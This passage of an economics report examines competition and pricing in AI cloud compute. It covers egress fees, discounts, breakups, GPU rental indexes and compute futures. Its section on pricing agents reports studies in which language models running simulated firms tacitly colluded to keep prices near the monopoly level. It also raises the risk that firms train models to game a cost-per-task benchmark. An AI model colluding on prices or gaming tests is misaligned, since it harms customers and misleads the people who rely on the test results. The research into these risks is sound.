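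The fee for moving data is often a minor part of the cost of leaving. Suppose a business would have to pay $50,000 to move its data to another cloud and $400,000 for engineers to rebuild its software there. Its provider can charge up to $450,000 more than a rival over the life of the contract before the business gains by leaving. Abolishing the fee lowers that limit only to $400,000. The Act also requires providers to remove technical obstacles to switching, which could reduce the cost of leaving by more but is harder to enforce. The Act does not ban penalties for ending a contract early.

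AI developers may gain less from the ban than other customers. A developer might want to keep its data with one cloud and rent cheaper chips from another. Because it isn't leaving the first cloud, the ban doesn't apply, and the provider may still charge what each transfer costs. That is arguably the right price for someone who moves data every day. But limiting the charge to cost only helps if somebody checks that the provider isn't charging more. In September 2025 Google began offering these transfers free in the EU and Britain, which suggests that the cost is small.

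Britain has moved more slowly. In July 2025, after an inquiry of nearly two years, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market and that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. It concluded that egress fees and technical obstacles helped keep customers from leaving. Instead of banning the fees, the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers to set rules for the two companies. The CMA later used the same kind of powers to make Google offer publishers an opt-out.

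The inquiry also examined committed-spend discounts, which a customer receives for promising to spend a certain amount. These can make it hard for a rival to win part of a customer's business. Suppose a customer needs cloud services with a list price of $10 million but could move only $2 million of them to a rival. Its current provider offers 10 percent off if the customer buys everything from it, for a total of $9 million. If the customer moves the $2 million portion, it loses the discount and pays its current provider $8 million for the remainder. The rival must then charge less than $1 million, half the list price of that portion, to save the customer money.

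However, banning the discount would immediately cost this customer $1 million if it stayed with the provider and the list price didn't change. The CMA did not find that the discounts were harming competition. A rival that can take over all of a customer's work needs to match only the 10 percent discount, so any harm depends on how much of the work can move. If the Data Act makes moving easier, these discounts should become less of an obstacle.

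### Whether rate-setting would slow AI down

Goldstein and Salib think it would be a serious mistake to regulate AI companies like utilities, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. A government that lets one company run an industry has to control quality as well as price, or the company will cut quality. The government can set standards itself or invite companies to bid to meet its specification. Either way, officials have to decide in advance which improvements are worth making.

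Goldstein and Salib think officials would probably do this badly, but so would anyone else, because leading researchers disagree deeply about how AI will develop. The only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They expect the resulting innovations to be worth far more than the work duplicated when several companies train similar models.

Narechania and Sitaraman answer that delaying regulation also does harm. As Goldstein and Salib summarise their argument, competition is already suffering, and a fully established monopolist would be better able to resist regulation later. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest other measures, including public funding for competitors and companies that distribute their profits to users. Goldstein and Salib object that these measures conflict, because utility regulation manages a monopoly while new competitors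 are meant to end it. The conflict is less serious if governments use different measures for different layers, for example by regulating access to a cloud and leaving the models that run on it to compete.

The argument for acting early is stronger for access rules than for price caps. If a market turns out to be competitive, a duty to treat customers equally does limited harm, whereas a cap that is slightly too low can stop the next model from being developed. The innovation objection is also weaker where the product changes slowly. For example, a regulator can estimate the cost of moving a file between two data centres without forecasting how AI will develop. Goldstein and Salib's case against rate-setting covers only models, not chips or cloud computing.

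### Breaking up companies

A government could also forbid a company from owning businesses in several layers of the industry. A cloud company that sold no models would have little reason to favour one model developer over another, and no official would have to estimate its costs. Von Thun and Hanley recommend this separation where it is needed to guarantee fair access to inputs such as computing power.

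But separation can raise prices. In the earlier example of two monopolists, the public paid 80 when each layer had its own owner and 60 when one company owned both. If many companies compete in the upper layer, the price is 60 with or without separation. Customers then gain nothing directly, but rivals in that layer get a fairer chance. The case for separation is stronger when it divides a monopoly from a competitive business than when it creates two monopolies.

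American judges have been unwilling to order breakups. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and wrote that the government had "overreached," because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restrictions. In September 2026 another federal judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business and ordered changes in its conduct instead (Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). The Department of Justice (2026) welcomed the changes as substantial relief. They include a duty to make Google's products work closely with rivals'. American competition agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, although trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Separating cloud and AI businesses would probably require a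 new law.

### A public provider

A government could also restrain the price by selling AI itself, without knowing the private company's costs. Suppose a public provider offers a model that is worth 20 less per unit to every buyer than the private company's, and charges its running cost of 20. The private company then can't charge more than 40 without losing its customers. At 40 it sells 60 units and earns 1,200, which is enough to cover the 1,000 for training.

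But taxpayers have to pay for the public model, and a better public model could do the same damage as a low cap. If it were worth only 10 less per unit than the private company's model, the company could charge no more than 30. It would earn 700 and have no reason to train its next model. The technology would then advance only if the public provider took over that work.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public provider would get that far. It would have to match the enormous pay offered to leading researchers and compete for scarce chips, and its spending might mostly displace private investment. But they would support a public laboratory with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue. On a smaller scale, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public open-weight model, in September 2025, along with details of its training data and methods.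 Apertus was well behind the frontier, but researchers can inspect it in ways that commercial developers rarely allow.

A government could avoid the cost of training a model by running another developer's open-weight model. Private hosts already do this and compete on price, so a public host would add little. It might do more for developers who need large clusters of chips, which few companies can supply, but it would have to buy most of those chips from Nvidia at Nvidia's price.

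## Making compute and model prices public

Governments can also try to make prices better known rather than control them. A customer who knows what others pay can bargain harder, and an investor who knows what computing power will rent for can judge whether to build more of it. Several companies already publish rental prices for AI chips, and exchanges want to list contracts based on them.

### Why computing prices are hard to read

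SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that each provider negotiates GPU rents with each customer and that the terms rarely become public. CME Group (2026), which runs some of the largest American futures exchanges, quotes Carmen Li, chief executive of the index company Silicon Data. Li says two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity. She has a commercial interest in making prices public, but the yearly rents given earlier, from $9.7 million to about $40 million per megawatt, suggest she is right that prices vary widely.

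Compute contracts would be hard to compare even if they were all public. A company that signed a five-year contract in 2025 will probably still pay the agreed rent in 2029, whatever has happened to the supply of chips. Some customers pay partly in shares or with an investor's credits, so the listed price overstates what they gave up.

Cloud companies also differ in quality, and SemiAnalysis grades them on criteria such as security, storage, network speed and reliability. Suppose one provider charges $3.00 an hour for chips that are down 10 percent of the time, and another charges $3.20 for chips that are down 2 percent of the time. If both bill for downtime, a usable hour costs $3.33 from the first provider and $3.27 from the second.

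### How the rental indexes work

Silicon Data launched the first daily index of GPU rents in May 2025. The index covered the H100 and drew on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, adjusted for differences in how providers configure the chip (Silicon Data, 2025). Ornn's index uses only completed rentals (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

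SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from large clouds, smaller AI clouds and marketplaces, with more weight on the large clouds. The company rejects any price that jumps implausibly far, and if a source misses an hour, the company reuses that source's last price for a limited time. For the H100 alone, it adds surveys of contract prices.

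Price surveys cover contracts that are never published online, but respondents may profit from reporting false prices. Banks, for example, misreported their borrowing costs for years to move Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that relied on their own estimates.

Platts, the S&P Global division known for its oil prices, joined the other publishers on 1 December 2026. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that Platts publishes 16 prices a day. They cover four Nvidia chips, rented either on demand or on terms that let the provider interrupt the work. Platts states each price both per hour and per million output tokens.

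The price per token could help outsiders estimate markups. A chip that rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 83 cents per million. If a provider sold those tokens for $5 per million, its Lerner index would be about 0.83. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumptions about which model the chip runs and how busy it is.

### Why the indexes disagreed

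In the three months to early December 2026, Ornn's figure for the hourly rent of a B200 rose 40 percent, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis's rose 20 percent, from $5.52 to $6.62 (Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*). The gap between the two figures grew from 86 cents to $2.30.

Outsiders can't fully explain the gap because SemiAnalysis doesn't disclose its exact weights, but the difference between the two methods is a likely cause. Suppose a large cloud lists B200s at $6 and has none left, while a smaller one rents out its last few at $10. An index of completed rentals would be $10, while an average that gave the large cloud's list price double weight would be $7.33.

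When chips are easier to find, completed rentals can cost less than advertised rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals from smaller AI clouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The article warns that the two figures cover different data and periods, so bargaining may not explain all of the difference.

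A price index can also miss a shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand H100s sold out in February 2026, and rents on longer contracts rose by about a third between January and March. Yet its composite index barely moved, from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March. A chip that nobody can rent produces no new price, so an average may be least informative when chips are scarcest. Publishing how many chips are available and how long customers wait for them would help reveal shortages that the index misses.

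### How the planned futures would work

A future is a contract that fixes a price now for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one for the H100 chip and one for the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month. Traders agree a price per GPU-hour, so a one-cent change is worth $7.30 per contract. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months. When a contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index in cash, and neither side delivers any chips.

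Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 B200s next June and buys 1,000 June contracts at $7. The table shows what happens if it rents the chips at the index price.

| Index in June | Rent for the month | Gain or loss on futures | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.65 million | −$1.46 million | $5.11 million |
| $7 | $5.11 million | $0 | $5.11 million |
| $9 | $6.57 million | +$1.46 million | $5.11 million |

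The start-up has fixed its cost at $7 an hour only if its rent follows the index. If the index is $9 and its provider charges $10, it pays $8 an hour after its $2 gain on the futures. The recent $2.30 gap between two B200 indexes suggests that such mismatches could be large. And if there are no chips to rent in June, the start-up can't get the computers it needs, even with $1.46 million from the futures.

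Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced a competing set of futures in May 2026. These would also settle in cash, but against Ornn's index. Chowdhry reports that they may cover the H200 and the RTX 5090, a chip for personal computers, as well as the H100 and B200. Trading has already begun outside exchanges, where FalconX, a trading firm, announced a swap based on Ornn's H100 index with the founder of the financial company Superstate. A single trade between financiers is little evidence that companies that rent chips want such contracts.

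The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, has delayed CME's launch of compute futures, which was planned for 5 October. On 21 September it extended its review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). It was concerned that an index might not represent a market of private contracts, and that a large provider or customer could move the index. 东方财富网's *CFTC延长审查期限，算力期货上市受阻* (2026) adds that the CFTC had asked the public in August about the size of the rental market, how easily people can trade in it, and customer protection.

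More than 100 responses had arrived by 29 October, when exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). One group had asked the CFTC to allow futures on token prices too, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). His complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't resolve the CFTC's questions about the index.

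### What a forward price can tell an investor

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents, both of which investors treat as measures of demand for AI, moved in opposite directions in 2026. Neither shows what a chip will earn in 2029, which matters more to someone deciding whether to build a data centre.

Futures prices would give a rough idea of whether building more compute will pay. Suppose a chip has to earn $90,000 over three years to pay for itself. If customers rent it every hour, its owner needs an average of $3.42 an hour. If the 36 monthly contracts trade at an average of $5 an hour, building looks worthwhile, and the owner can sell contracts to secure that income. If contract prices instead start at $9 and fall below $3 within a year, traders expect the shortage to end soon, and a chip that arrives late may never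 pay for itself. Traders have reason to forecast carefully because they lose money when they are wrong, but the prices also reflect the reward they want for taking risk.

A forward price can't show whether a rent is competitive. In the earlier example, a monopolist sells computing at 60 when its marginal cost is 20. If nobody expected that to change, next year's contract would also trade at about 60, which would be an accurate forecast of a price three times marginal cost. Nvidia could even benefit from published forward prices, because they would show how much cloud companies expect to earn from its chips and so how much it can charge for them.

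Large companies may also be able to move the index. Suppose a company holds contracts on 50,000 chips that together gain $36.5 million for every dollar the B200 index rises, and the index that month is the average price of completed rentals of 10,000 chips. If the company rents 2,000 of those chips at $5 above the going rate, it overpays by $7.3 million but raises the index by $1. Exchanges usually limit how many contracts one trader can hold to prevent this.

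An honest company can have the same effect when it changes its prices. The SpaceX rent cut mentioned earlier took the price from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh. If SpaceX supplied a fifth of the rentals in an index, its cut alone would lower the average by 90 cents. SemiAnalysis's rule against implausible jumps protects its index from some manipulation, but it could also delay the index in reflecting a real change like this one.

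### When published prices help sellers

Published prices can also help sellers keep prices high. An agreement between sellers, spoken or not, is hard to sustain because each can gain by secretly charging less. Suppose ten sellers share the monopoly profit of 1,600 a year from the earlier example. Each earns 160 a year, which is worth 1,600 today at an interest rate of 10 percent. A seller that slightly undercuts the others, and has enough chips to serve everyone, takes almost the whole 1,600 a year until they notice and the price collapses. If they take two years to notice, cheating is worth about 2,800. If they take a month, it is worth about 133, far less than the 1,600 from keeping its price high.

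In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Concrete makers had been giving customers confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that publicity would make them compete harder. Within a year, average prices of those grades had risen by 15 to 20 percent. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) found that neither a building boom nor a lack of capacity explained much of the rise. They concluded that publication had weakened competition by showing each firm what its rivals charged.

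Ready-mixed concrete suits this kind of coordination unusually well. It sets too quickly to travel far, so each area has few sellers, and one firm's concrete is much like another's. Many more companies rent out GPUs, and the indexes publish averages without naming sellers. If one of four sellers cuts its price from $2.05 to $1.50, the average falls by 14 cents, and the others will probably notice. With 34 sellers, the same cut lowers the average by less than 2 cents. The risk of coordination is therefore greater for large clusters, which few companies can supply, than for single chips.

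Publishing prices has helped customers in the bond market. Since 2002, American bond dealers have had to report their trades, which are then made public. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman, 2006) estimated that the cost of trading the bonds covered fell by about half. Customers had been paying too much because they didn't know the going price. Some GPU customers are probably overpaying for the same reason, so publishing prices could lower rents for small buyers even if it helped the largest sellers coordinate.

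### Pricing agents built on language models

Sellers may soon leave these decisions to AI models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four models that each ran a firm in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist owning all four firms would have charged 2.05. In every round, the models saw all four firms' prices for the last 20 rounds. They could not communicate and were instructed only to maximize long-run profit.

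Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds. The table shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly the firms captured when all four used the same model.

| Model in all four firms | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

GPT failed because it raised prices above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because it competed. The other models often didn't undercut each other, even though a firm that dropped its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34. The market in which each model ran one firm was less collusive than the average market in which one model ran every firm. But mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion, because markets that included Gemini tended to have higher prices.

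Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the results may not hold for stronger models. The study's market was also far simpler than real GPU rental. However, Lee cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

The information given to language models that set prices also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested models as sellers of identical products, where theory predicts prices near marginal cost. Models that set a price every round after reading the full record of past prices, including their rival's, could keep prices high. Models that read a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differed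 in several ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that access to a rival's prices caused the difference.

With older kinds of pricing software, more information had the opposite effect. Pairs of programs that learned from their rival's prices settled on prices near cost within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000. Publishing prices might therefore make some pricing software more competitive and others less competitive.

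Competition law would be hard to apply to the harmful kind, because it generally requires an agreement and the models in these experiments never made one. It may be easier to limit what data pricing software can read. American agencies once treated some exchanges of price data as safe if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than 25% of the data. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, and the Justice Department worried that modern software could make even old, combined data useful to competitors.

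### What companies might have to disclose

A law could require companies to report every GPU rental, including its length, its side conditions and any payment in credits or shares. These reports would be much more complete than the current indexes, which depend on what companies choose to reveal. Lawmakers would also have to decide who should see the reports, which is the harder decision.

Reports that only a regulator sees can't help sellers coordinate. Energy traders in the EU already report their wholesale deals to a public agency, which looks for manipulation. A similar register for chips and computing would make it easier to check whether Nvidia rewards customers who buy its networking equipment, or whether a cloud company favours a developer it partly owns. But customers and investors wouldn't see a confidential register, so they would still have to guess at prices.

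A regulator can publish averages from confidential reports. Large American meatpackers have to tell the Department of Agriculture what they pay for livestock, under a 1999 law that responded partly to farmers' complaints about the packers' buying power. The department publishes combined prices but withholds any figure for which one company supplied more than 70 percent of the data. Under the same limit, a regulator could publish average GPU rental prices if enough cloud providers reported. It could not publish an average price for the chips themselves, because Nvidia's share of that market in 2023 was well over 70 percent. Prices would therefore go unpublished where one firm has the most market power. A regulator could drop the limit and publish Nvidia's average price, but other chip makers could use it to decide how little they need to undercut Nvidia.

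Models need a different kind of disclosure, because their list prices are already public. *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, published in The Innermost Loop by an adviser who helped form Ornn, describes Ornn's indexes of what customers actually pay Anthropic and OpenAI. Ornn divides the total paid to each company by the number of tokens sold, so the result includes discounts that price lists leave out. But like other average token prices, it falls when customers move to cheaper models and doesn't show how many tokens a job takes.

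A standard for stating the cost per completed task would fill that gap. An independent tester could give every model the same contracts to summarise or programs to correct, set a pass mark, and divide the total bill, including hidden reasoning and failed attempts, by the number of tasks that passed. It would repeat the test after each update. The law firm in the earlier example could then compare the two models without testing them. Rivals could find out most of this by running the test themselves, so the standard would raise the risk of coordination less than publishing private contracts would.

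Companies would try to do well on the test, and could train a model to be brief and cheap only on the standard tasks. European car makers have to state fuel consumption under a standard procedure, and the International Council on Clean Transportation found that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on fuel use, exceeded the official figures by about 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015. The tester of AI models would need to change the tasks often and keep them secret until each test, and a business with unusual work would still have to run its own tests.
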